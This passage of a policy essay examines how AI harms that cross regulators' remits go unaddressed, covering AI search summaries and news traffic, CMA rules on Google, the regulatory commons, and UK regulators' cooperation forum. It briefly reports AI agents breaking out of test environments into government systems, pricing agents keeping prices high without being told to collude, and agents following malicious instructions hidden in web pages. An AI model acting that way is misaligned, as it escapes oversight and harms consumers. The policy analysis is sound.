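The effect on clicks is the best understood. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews appeared on about 40% of US searches by mid-2026, and that in two randomised experiments they reduced clicks to websites by about 40% on those searches. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes one of the experiments, which involved 1,000 people over two weeks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a 38% reduction, apparently from the same experiment, and adds that people were no more satisfied with their searches when they saw Overviews. The links inside the summaries hardly make up for the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors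 On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed volunteers' browsing and found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits.

If searches with a summary would otherwise have produced as many clicks as other searches, websites would lose 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their clicks from American Google searches. That is an average across all kinds of websites, and the figure for news could be quite different.

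Publishers' own losses are less certain. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next that found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in publishers' visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says that DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, but this is the worst case from a company with a strong interest in the outcome. Some sites may gain. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* contrasts its findings for Wikipedia with a positive effect on Reddit, which Overviews often cite and which has a data-sharing agreement with Google.

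The next steps in the chain, from lost visits to fewer reporters and weaker local news, are mostly conjecture. None of these studies counts reporters, and newspapers were cutting staff long before Google introduced Overviews, so a fall in news jobs would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The evidence that losing a newspaper affects local government is better. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a newspaper closed, which they attributed to weaker scrutiny. Those closures had other causes, but one caused by AI summaries would presumably do similar damage.

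The CMA has intervened near the start of the chain. In June 2026 it turned its January proposal into binding rules (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Google may not demote publishers in ordinary search results for keeping their content out of its AI search features. Publishers will be able to withhold single pages or whole sections of a site. They will also be able to keep content out of the training of Google's AI models, including fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Google must credit its sources clearly and show publishers how people engage with their content in AI features. It has nine months to make the changes, and the CMA will receive compliance reports every six months in the first year. Separate rules require Google to rank ordinary results fairly and share data with other services (Saran, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*,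 2026).

Google has offered websites worldwide an opt-out since 31 August, but a site that uses it gives up the clicks that its citations bring. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* points out that the site may lose more if its competitors stay. Suppose ten newspapers report the same council vote. If one opts out, Google can still summarise the other nine, so that newspaper loses its citation and gains nothing. If all ten opted out, Google would have a reason to pay them, but an agreement to opt out together might breach competition law. Each newspaper may therefore sensibly stay in an arrangement that all of them dislike.

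Google has also begun placing its Top Stories links inside Overviews, so a site that opts out may lose a prominent position (Southern, 2026, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*). Some publishers wanted to see their click data before testing the opt-out, and Google had to supply that data in Britain by 3 December (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). It is therefore too early to say whether the opt-out works.

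Some publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to leave, and asked it to move faster towards fair payment. The CMA replied that the opt-out would improve their bargaining position and that it would bring forward further measures if needed. It wants publishers' businesses to remain viable, and expects consumers to benefit from better web content. But it defines "publisher" as anyone who puts content on the web, so a recipe site has the same rights as a newspaper. It leaves copyright policy to the government, and its rules bind only Google. If readers switch to a rival's chatbot, the newspaper loses the same visits and the CMA's requirement doesn't help.

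If AI draws readers away from a local newspaper, the paper's photographer could lose her job, even though AI can't do much of her work because she has to be at the football match. Labour ministries could miss this effect because official measures of exposure are based on the tasks that AI could perform, so vacancy figures for exposed occupations would not necessarily include her. Ofcom's plurality power doesn't apply either, because there is no merger.

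A successful remedy could also replace one problem with another by making newspapers dependent on Google. The CMA hopes that publishers will negotiate better deals, but Google could harm a newspaper that relies on its payments by not renewing them. In Australia, Meta announced in 2024 that it would stop paying news publishers once their existing deals ended. A state subsidy would create a similar dependence on ministers. These risks don't make the remedy wrong, since a bankrupt newspaper isn't independent either, and the idea that payments would soften anyone's reporting is conjecture. But if the CMA judged success by the size of the payments, it might mistake newspapers' dependence for success.

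### Conflict and resistance

Publishers complained about their losses, the CMA acted, and within three months Google had introduced a new setting worldwide. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of response. In Jedlička's reading, both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only reinforcing feedback, in which one loss leads to another, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

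History suggests that workers displaced by AI would resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička notes that the people AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely. The EU's stronger social protection, for instance, might soften the impact of job losses.

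He proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before the breakthrough happens. He compares the power of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Predictions about AI could have the opposite effect and provoke resistance that proves them wrong.

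Jedlička is right that neither work says much about organised conflict, but he overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They discuss votes, strikes and the threat of revolt at length, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. A state with advanced AI might predict a protest and shut it down before it had any effect.

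Suppose the numerical illustration is changed so that pushback, which undoes 15% of the index each year, is multiplied by the share of influence people still have (one minus the index). The limit of 0.20 then disappears. The index rises slowly, passes 0.25 in year 25 and then speeds up. A regulator watching the first ten years would see it reach only 0.16 and might reasonably conclude that society was coping.

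So the disagreement is largely about timing. People still have nearly all their means of resistance, which favours Jedlička for now. But his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

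Pushback may also target the wrong problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests, in a scenario set around 2049, that visible crises will keep drawing governments' attention away from slow losses. For example, ministers rush to rescue a collapsing industry while people's role in the wider economy keeps shrinking. The scenario isn't evidence, but the resistance to AI summaries fits it quite well. That resistance came from organised companies that could count their lost clicks, whereas graduates who can't find work and residents whose council no longer gets press coverage have no trade association to complain for them.

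*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a different criticism. It accepts the danger but rejects the idea that the three systems matter equally. It argues that the trouble starts with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Distorted values produce bad politics, then bad economic regulation, and then faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. If this is right, media regulators matter most, but their powers over lawful speech are deliberately narrow.

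The evidence offered for this is thin. *Memetic Capture* treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections, but cites only a book chapter from 2014. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and reported in *Science* in 2023 that this had not significantly changed how polarised the users were. The experiment lasted three months, which is short for an effect that is supposed to build up over decades.

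## Why harms between remits go unclaimed, and evidence of the gap

If a town loses its payroll jobs, then its newspaper, and then any close scrutiny of its council, several public bodies have an interest in part of what happened, but none has a duty to deal with all of it. Legal scholars explained this kind of neglect long before ChatGPT, often with examples from environmental regulation. In their accounts, a competent, diligent regulator can have sensible reasons for leaving a shared problem alone, even when every other regulator is doing the same.

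### Remits written for earlier problems

Legislatures usually create a regulator, or extend its remit, after a particular harm has become hard to ignore, and the law describes that harm as it looked at the time. Computer Weekly reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 that AI is regulated in the UK, "but only incidentally and not well". This regulation is incidental in that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine a recruitment tool because it processes personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can do so because the tool may discriminate. When a company stops recruiting clerks altogether, it has no applicants' data to process and treats all would-be applicants the same, so neither body has grounds to step in.

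Remits also accumulate. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain that American agencies' powers often develop piecemeal, as each Congress adds duties to those that earlier Congresses assigned. The result may be something "no one would vote for again", although a majority voted for each part. It is hard to undo, because congressional committees guard the agencies they oversee, agencies resist losing powers, and groups lobby to keep the agencies that benefit them.

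Politicians sometimes fight to get a new responsibility for an agency. In 2009 Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, insisted that a climate bill let the Department of Agriculture, not the Environmental Protection Agency, certify which farm emissions would count as carbon offsets. That power mattered a great deal to farmers. A committee chairman seems less likely to fight for the job of dealing with a slow decline in office work, because that job would bring an agency few grateful constituents and a lot of blame if the decline continued.

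### Why each regulator may leave a problem to others

The legal scholar William Buzbee calls this situation a *regulatory commons*. In the tragedy of the commons, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each of them gains from adding a cow while they all share the damage. In a regulatory commons, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and officials underuse it because whoever acts bears the burden but has to share the credit.

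Buzbee points out that people are unlikely to blame a regulator for a bad situation that already existed. A regulator also can't control other bodies, whose decisions may undo its work. If Britain's work and pensions ministry paid to retrain payroll clerks, for example, employers would still pay National Insurance on a clerk's wages and none on the software that could replace her. Buzbee adds that departing from the status quo is especially unattractive when the harm is dispersed and many bodies have some authority over it.

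Regulators can each make a sensible decision and together leave the public worse off. Suppose a study of AI's effects on a region's jobs, newspapers and councils would cost £2 million and enable the authorities to prevent £6 million of harm, split equally among the remits of four regulators. If each regulator counts only the £1.5 million of harm prevented within its own remit, all four will decline to pay for the study, and the public will lose a net gain of £4 million. More generally, if a harm *B* falls evenly across *n* remits and addressing it costs *C*, no regulator that counts only its own share will act alone when *B*/*n* is less than *C*, even if *B* is much greater than *C*.

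A regulator would, however, gain by paying for the whole study if a large enough share of the harm fell in its own field. In the example, that share is anything over a third. This may help to explain why the CMA acted on Google's AI summaries, since Google's power over search was already within its remit, regardless of the effect on local newspapers.

An agency can pursue some problems and avoid others, even if, as Freeman and Rossi expect, it fights for bigger budgets and resists any loss of authority. Two regulators investigated the sexualised images that Grok made on X, a case that involved a famous company and widespread public anger. By contrast, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom knew of no British organisation with power over lawful misinformation. The contrast fits Buzbee's theory but doesn't prove it, because some harms go unclaimed when a legislature decides that no one should regulate them,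 and Parliament deliberately left lawful misinformation out of the Online Safety Act.

### Overlaps, fragments and gaps

President Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department was in charge of them in salt water. Freeman and Rossi call powers like these *fragmented*, because each agency has authority over one part of a larger problem. Powers *overlap* when two or more agencies have the same or similar functions.

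Overlap can blur responsibility, since each agency may assume the other is dealing with the problem. Freeman and Rossi cite another legal scholar, Jason Marisam, who argues that this is the most common result of giving two agencies the same job. But a second agency can also catch what the first misses. In Freeman and Rossi's example, the bureau that supervises offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, and Coast Guard inspectors find the violation when they visit the rig. They conclude that it is hard to generalise about when overlap helps.

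Fragmentation has a different weakness. Each department might protect the salmon adequately in its own waters while upstream dams and fishing at sea together wiped them out. AI's cross-domain effects raise the same problem and a further one. Some department is in charge of the salmon at every stage of their lives, but no authority can act at any stage against the gradual disappearance of payroll jobs.

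It matters what people mean when they complain that AI regulation is fragmented. In *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, Camacho and Glicksman (2021) distinguish how centralised authority is, how much regulators' powers overlap, and how much regulators coordinate. They warn that confusing these leads governments to misdiagnose failures and choose the wrong remedy. For example, if two regulators each assume that the other is acting, better coordination may be enough. If neither has the legal power to act, coordinating or even merging them would not provide it.

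Camacho and Glicksman also argue that governments can allocate research, analysis, planning, standard-setting and enforcement differently, rather than giving them all to one body. Separating the tasks helps to locate the gaps for structural harm. Data collection is in fairly good shape, since governments in Britain and America collect figures on jobs and Ofcom measures how many people use chatbots. For jobs and lawful speech, regulators mostly lack the power to respond. For effects that pass from jobs to newspapers to politics, the gap comes earlier, at the analysis stage, because no regulator has a duty to analyse the separate figures together. The British government's central risk team was supposed to do something like this, but it is unclear whether the team still exists.

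### Growth duties and frozen budgets

A 2015 law requires many British regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and ministers extended the duty to Ofcom in 2024. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that growth and protection from harm "do not need to be in tension". He mentioned the ICO's advice service for start-ups and its *sandboxes*, schemes in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision. He is often right about faulty products, because a privacy problem is usually cheaper to fix while engineers are still designing the software.

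Smakman and Davies (2024) are more worried. Their study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *New rules?*, compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions through case studies that drew on expert interviews. They concluded that giving regulators secondary objectives such as innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety "without yielding significant public benefit". This judgement rests on qualitative evidence about other industries, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI.

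The conflict is more direct with structural harm, however, than in any of Malcolm's examples. When a payroll company produces the same work with 30 clerks instead of 100, each remaining clerk's output more than triples, and economists record this as productivity growth. A regulator that slowed the change would give up some of the growth it is supposed to consider. It could still do so, since regulators only have to weigh growth against their other aims, but a reluctant regulator could cite the duty as a respectable reason to do nothing. Smakman and Davies want regulators to have powers and duties to investigate AI's "longer-term structural impacts" as well as particular incidents, and such investigations would not themselves slow anything down.

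Money is also an obstacle. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the same hearing that the government set its budget at £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions. The budget has not changed since, although she expected a small increase in the next financial year. Stephenson called this a 35% cut. On her figure, the EHRC would now need about £26.3 million (17.1 ÷ 0.65) to do what £17.1 million paid for in 2012. It has also taken on extra work, such as overseeing employers' reports on the gender pay gap.

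A regulator with too little money pays for its legal duties first. The imaginary £2 million study would take nearly 12% of the EHRC's budget, and three other bodies could equally well pay for it, so it would be one of the easiest things to drop. Stephenson had an obvious interest in asking for more money, but the EHRC's budget has been frozen for over a decade, which supports her case.

Extra funding would not solve the whole problem, because it would not widen any regulator's remit. Ofcom is much better funded than the EHRC but has no more power to keep a local newspaper open.

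### What American policy documents cover

If regulators and legislators neglect shared problems, structural harms should appear less often in policy documents than harms with an obvious owner. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency publications, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how well each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. Coverage of a risk counted as "good" only if the document clearly set out measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. A mention of a few sentences counted as minimal.

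| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 | 5% |
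| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The devaluation of human effort comes closest to gradual disempowerment. Hung and colleagues use the term for AI that reproduces human creativity and so destabilises economic and social systems that rely on people's effort. Only 2.3% of the documents mention it, while almost half mention system security. In total, at most eight of the 684 documents give good coverage to inequality and job quality, concentrated power or the devaluation of human effort. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for instance if several companies' pricing software learns to keep prices high.

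The figures for job quality are a little more encouraging than they look. Documents that mention inequality and job quality cover them well almost as often as documents that mention security cover security well, but far fewer documents mention inequality and job quality at all. Documents that mention pollution of the information ecosystem cover it well even more often than those on security do, though that category includes misinformation as well as the effects of personalised news.

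The 251 documents that mention competitive dynamics do not necessarily address structural harms, even though competitive pressure is a structural cause. Hung and colleagues define this risk as a race in which developers release unsafe or error-prone systems. A document can therefore discuss competition between AI companies at length and still cover only accidents, not what happens when the systems work.

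Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk. The ratings came from a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers in between. To measure the mismatch, Hung and colleagues converted the ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, then subtracted the share of documents on each risk that mentioned the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation (a 5, which converts to 1), but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the mismatch is 0.80. Across all the risks, finance had the largest mismatch of any sector.

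This comparison is less informative than the counts. No sector is likely to appear in every document, so the formula gives a positive mismatch in most cases, and Hung and colleagues present their scores only as a way to rank sectors. The ratings also measure how vulnerable a sector is, not how important a risk is to society. A harm spread thinly across all 14 sectors could be very important to society without any sector being rated highly vulnerable to it.

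Finance also shows the study's biggest limit. American banks are regulated mostly under laws that don't mention AI, and the dataset generally leaves out laws that aren't specifically about AI. Sectoral regulators mostly enforce these general laws. The dataset omits the Sherman and Clayton Acts for the same reason, so its low count for concentrated power is weak evidence of what competition authorities could do. Leaving out general laws matters less for jobs, where the main one on mass layoffs only requires employers to give notice, so the low count there is better evidence of a real gap.

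The study has other weaknesses that could bias its counts in either direction. It mixes enacted laws with proposals and counts a failed bill as much as a major executive order, so even the count of 36 documents may overstate what the government has done about job quality. The researchers chose their language model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. Coding errors would distort the counts most for the rarest risks. If the model overlooked ten relevant documents on each subject, the correct count for the devaluation of human effort would be 26 instead of 16, an increase of more than 60%, while the count for system security would rise by only 3%.

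Hung and colleagues observe that the gaps tend to occur where harms are "indirect or cumulative", technically or politically complex, or not clearly anyone's responsibility. Buzbee's theory would predict much the same. But the counts can't show why legislators and officials wrote so little about these risks. Some may think that job losses are unlikely or that the market will correct them. Hung and colleagues also suggest that people find it hard to agree about harms that raise questions about who should gain and who should lose.

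### Two parliamentary diagnoses

Two parliamentary committees found serious gaps in Britain's regulation of AI in the autumn of 2026. In September, after ten oral evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body coordinating them. The committee was worried that people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress, but its description could also explain why structural harms go unclaimed.

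The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives as examples sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that fall hardest on ethnic minorities, tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and cameras that recognise people's faces in public without their consent. In each case a victim could in principle complain about what happened to them. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said in the announcement of its report that the aim was that "you, as an individual, know when AI is being used" in decisions that affect you.

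Redress of this kind would do little for a graduate who can't find an accounting job, because no company has made a decision about her that she could challenge. The human rights committee's report is good evidence that nobody coordinates Britain's AI regulators, which matters for any kind of harm. But the committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its report is weak evidence of how much structural harm the lack of coordination allows.

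In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten "critical gaps", all concerning the safety of the most advanced AI. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Developers don't have to give the government access to their models, submit their safety claims to independent checks, provide evidence of safety before release or report serious incidents. The committee also wanted a power to halt deployments and tighter controls on models that companies are training or using internally. It found too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate liability and redress, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

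Closing all ten gaps would do little for the payroll clerks, since the software that replaces them is safe. The first gap is a partial exception, because a government that had to define acceptable harm might include job losses. Closing the other nine would give the government better control over what AI systems do, but not over what happens to people when employers use those systems successfully.

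The committee discusses AI's effect on the economy mainly as a benefit. It quotes estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which it calculates could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. One of its two sources for these estimates is the government's January assessment of AI and the labour market, which also reported the steep fall in job adverts in exposed occupations. The report is the first of a series, and the committee took evidence in April on AI and the future of the workforce, so it may well return to jobs.

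The gaps that the two reports found do not by themselves prove a structural gap. MPs who have just heard that AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems have good reason to deal with that first, so the committees' priorities do not show that structural harm is unimportant.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

The pattern is similar outside Britain and America. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) covers places that have no developer of the most advanced AI, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya, the EU and the UK. It reviews their rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

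Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. This supports the idea that remits follow earlier problems, though an old remit can still work, as data protection law does for many uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found that legal duties tend to apply to the organisations the older law already covered. In Brazil, for instance, a binding resolution on synthetic campaign material applies to the people who distribute it but not to the developer of the model that made it. Prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until somebody does harm.

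Governments have been much more willing to monitor AI than to control it. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI systems can act on what they find. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, so a company can identify a serious risk and keep the analysis to itself. Britain has ten provisions under which public authorities assess risks, about a third of all such provisions in the sample and more than any other jurisdiction. On paper, this makes Britain unusually well placed to notice harms that cross remits. But Schwab and colleagues recorded only what the texts require, and some of those ten provisions may have very little effect in practice.

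The study has limited relevance to structural harm because it deals with dangerous models, and its authors did not look for labour, competition or media law. They also chose their twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world. But one result bears directly on cumulative harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act had a mechanism for combining related incidents that each fell below the reporting threshold, and they found the same omission across their own sample. An authority could therefore miss a large harm made up of many small failures, even under laws designed to detect failures.

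## Cooperation among regulators without a new authority

A *cooperation forum* is a standing arrangement in which regulators share knowledge while each keeps its own powers. It is a cheap way to get work done that no single regulator will pay for. Four regulators might each decline to fund the imaginary £2 million study because it would prevent only £1.5 million of harm in each one's field. If they split the bill, each pays £500,000 and all four gain. Two regulators could also fund it and still gain, at £1 million each. But if only one of the four belonged to the forum, it would again have to pay £2 million for a £1.5 million benefit. The value of a forum therefore depends heavily on which regulators join.

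### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), at first an observer, became a full member in April 2021. They had a practical reason to cooperate. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, gives the example of a banner on a news site that asks readers to accept tracking. The ICO is responsible for whether readers' consent is valid. If a dominant platform designs the banner to draw data to itself and away from rivals, the CMA has an interest too. Scam advertisements on the same page may concern Ofcom, and advertisements for unregulated investments concern the FCA.

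The forum has around 20 full-time staff, according to Rijo. The four members fund it equally, and their chief executives agree its workplan each year. The DRCF describes itself as a voluntary body with no statutory remit, which "does not provide formal advice or direction" to its members. It cannot fine a company or order a member to open an investigation. Its staff support teams of experts from the four regulators, who do research and publish joint positions. The DRCF's *Annual Reports* list papers on AI assurance, synthetic media and online fraud, as well as the advice service for innovators. The DRCF (2026) plans to study consumers' attitudes to AI risks and review the regulatory measures for managing them.

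The forum's members have shown that they can resolve an overlap between their responsibilities. Google planned to block other companies' tracking cookies in its Chrome browser while keeping its own data about users. This might have improved privacy, but it could also have weakened rival advertising firms. The CMA and the ICO argued in a 2021 joint statement that privacy and competition were "complementary agendas", and they worked together on Google's plan. The CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google in 2022. Google eventually abandoned the plan, so nobody knows how well the compromise would have worked, but the two regulators did not make opposite demands of the company.

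The members cooperated again in autumn 2026, before the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to such agents. In November the four regulators wrote to the chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister about their joint work and what they expected of companies. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". They could make that complaint only because they had compared their dealings with companies, which partly answers Elizabeth Denham's worry about companies playing one regulator off against another.

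The regulators then acted separately. On the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) published a statement that covered only consumer law, though it noted that agents also had implications for data protection and financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covered financial services. This division of labour suits a product that several existing laws already cover. Loosemore points out that the division omits people who use agents to deal with public services, since they are not these regulators' main concern. He wants the government to set its own rules for those cases.

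### Who is not a member

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Electoral Commission and the labour ministries are not members. Ofcom explained that the founders wanted regulators "for whom digital regulation is core to their remit". That was a sensible test for disputes about cookies, but it excludes bodies whose main work is not digital regulation but is now affected by AI.

The forum holds quarterly roundtables with other regulators and involves some of them in work on AI. But they don't set its workplan, and small regulators may struggle to contribute. Anna Boaden of the EHRC told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that her organisation had "a lot of will but not a huge amount of resource".

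At the same hearing, Stephen Almond of the ICO said that some gaps would lie outside the regulators' "parishes". He was looking to the government's central risk function to identify them, but it is now uncertain whether that function will survive.

### The 2026 paper on agentic AI

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published in March, is the forum's most detailed recent attempt to look ahead, though it is not a statement of policy. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks, such as comparing insurance policies and buying one, with limited supervision. The forum's staff reviewed existing research and asked companies, academics and civil society for their views. They also borrowed four possible futures from an ICO report, each combining high or low capability with high or low adoption. In workshops, experts from the four regulators examined each future for places where their powers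 might reinforce each other or conflict.

One of their examples is a retailer's AI assistant that recommends products, applies discounts and arranges refunds. The ICO might ask whether the assistant made significant decisions about customers without meaningful human involvement. The FCA's rules could apply if it recommended store credit, Ofcom's if it searched several websites, and the CMA's if it misled customers about refunds or shared sensitive information with competitors. Any one of the four would find it hard to work through all of these questions alone.

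The regulators described a range of risks:

- agents may leak personal data or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page
- businesses may become tied to one supplier
- an agent may complete several steps so quickly that its user does not notice each decision
- people may stop shopping around and accept whatever their assistant favours
- highly personalised messages may manipulate people or make fraud more convincing

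The regulators also discussed the "many hands problem", in which responsibility is spread across the company that develops a model, the one that builds a system from it and the business that uses the system. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may not know whom to complain to. The regulators suggested that developers could build tools for monitoring and emergency shutdown, system providers could adapt those tools, and businesses that use the agents could supervise them. They stressed that an organisation remains legally responsible even when its agent acts autonomously. They did not apply this idea of spread responsibility to regulators, although a harm that falls under several remits can leave the public just as unsure whom to ask for help.

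The paper does consider some cumulative effects. In simulations, AI agents that set prices have kept them above the competitive level without being told to collude. The regulators warned that a network of agents could cause harm even if each agent looked harmless by itself. They also thought that relying on agents might gradually weaken people's ability to spot errors and question what they see online. These concerns fit existing remits, since the CMA protects competition and Ofcom promotes media literacy. A forum can therefore study cumulative harm when it bears on a member's remit.

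The regulators discussed employment only in terms of productivity. They cited a study in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, and a government trial in which 20,000 staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If 100 support workers each became 15% more productive, 87 of them could resolve the same number of issues. The regulators wrote about freeing people for "higher value tasks" but did not discuss what would happen to the other 13. They gave political influence even less attention, briefly mentioning AI-driven influence campaigns in a passage about manipulation and fraud.

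The regulators acknowledged this limit, writing that agentic AI might raise "broader societal and environmental concerns", but left these out because they fell outside the members' remits. This was proper for bodies that must spend their money on their own functions. But even in an exercise designed to look ahead, the four regulators did not examine issues outside their powers or name anyone else who should.

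The regulators' joint plans were also mainly for research. They agreed to study consumer robots, attitudes to AI, how people will interact with digital services, and how new technology may change daily life. Individual members kept other work, such as the ICO's legal code on automated decisions and the FCA's schemes for testing AI. The regulators did not agree to open a joint investigation or to measure AI agents' combined effect on jobs and public debate. The DRCF's later consultation, *Call for Input*, asks who consumers think should answer for harm from AI and whether they trust the ways to get redress. This goes further towards addressing the many hands problem, but only for people who know that an AI system has harmed them.

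### The Lords' criticism of 2021

Rijo reports that in December 2021 the Communications and Digital Committee welcomed the forum as "a small step in the right direction" but objected that the forum could not tell its members what to do. The committee wanted Parliament to turn it into a Digital Regulation Board, with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between regulators. The government refused in March 2022, arguing that this could confuse regulators' independence and accountability.

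Ministers had a reasonable point. If the board told the ICO to accept a weaker privacy measure for the sake of competition, the ICO would still have its legal duties, and people might not know which of them to blame for the result. The members had asked for something more modest. IAPP's *DRCF submits response on the future of the digital regulatory landscape* reports that they suggested better provisions for sharing information and "embedding coherence and cooperation in the statutory framework".

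The forum has grown since then. It appointed its first chief executive in late 2021, started an international network in 2023 and published six annual workplans. The 2024 law on digital markets also requires the CMA to consult certain other regulators when using its new powers might seriously hamper their work. But the forum is still voluntary and can't impose a solution when its members fail to agree on one.

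That missing power matters less for structural harm than one might think from the peers' criticism. A board with authority over the CMA and Ofcom could have told them to cooperate, but it could not have given either responsibility for addressing the loss of payroll jobs.

### Australia and the United States

In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, Schlesinger and Kretschmer report that Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland have adopted models related to the British forum. They had unusual access to the forum, interviewed people there, and consider it a notable innovation. The spread of the model is better evidence that it is notable than that it works, because regulators may like an arrangement that costs little and takes no powers away from them.

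Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) brings together the authorities for competition, media, online safety and privacy. According to Digital Policy Alert, they began working together in 2022 and signed a memorandum formalising the arrangement in June 2026. The forum plans to improve how its members share information and to look for possible legal reforms together. Joint proposals could help with a harm that no member has the power to address. But this forum also has no labour or electoral bodies, so its members are most likely to propose reforms in the fields they already regulate.

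American agencies have gone further on a narrower subject. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued joint standards for cars, an example of coordination that Freeman and Rossi discuss. The EPA could regulate greenhouse gases and NHTSA could regulate fuel economy, so both had authority over the same engines. They shared their technical analysis and wrote compatible standards, each under its own statute, so that carmakers could meet both by selling one range of cars across the country.

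The two agencies produced binding rules without a new authority, which shows that coordination can go beyond joint statements. But they had advantages that regulators of structural harm lack. Each already had the legal power to set standards, while no two agencies have similar powers over how many clerks an economy employs. The White House also wanted an agreement, and carmakers wanted to avoid conflicting rules. Even so, later administrations rewrote the standards.

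### Small changes that might help

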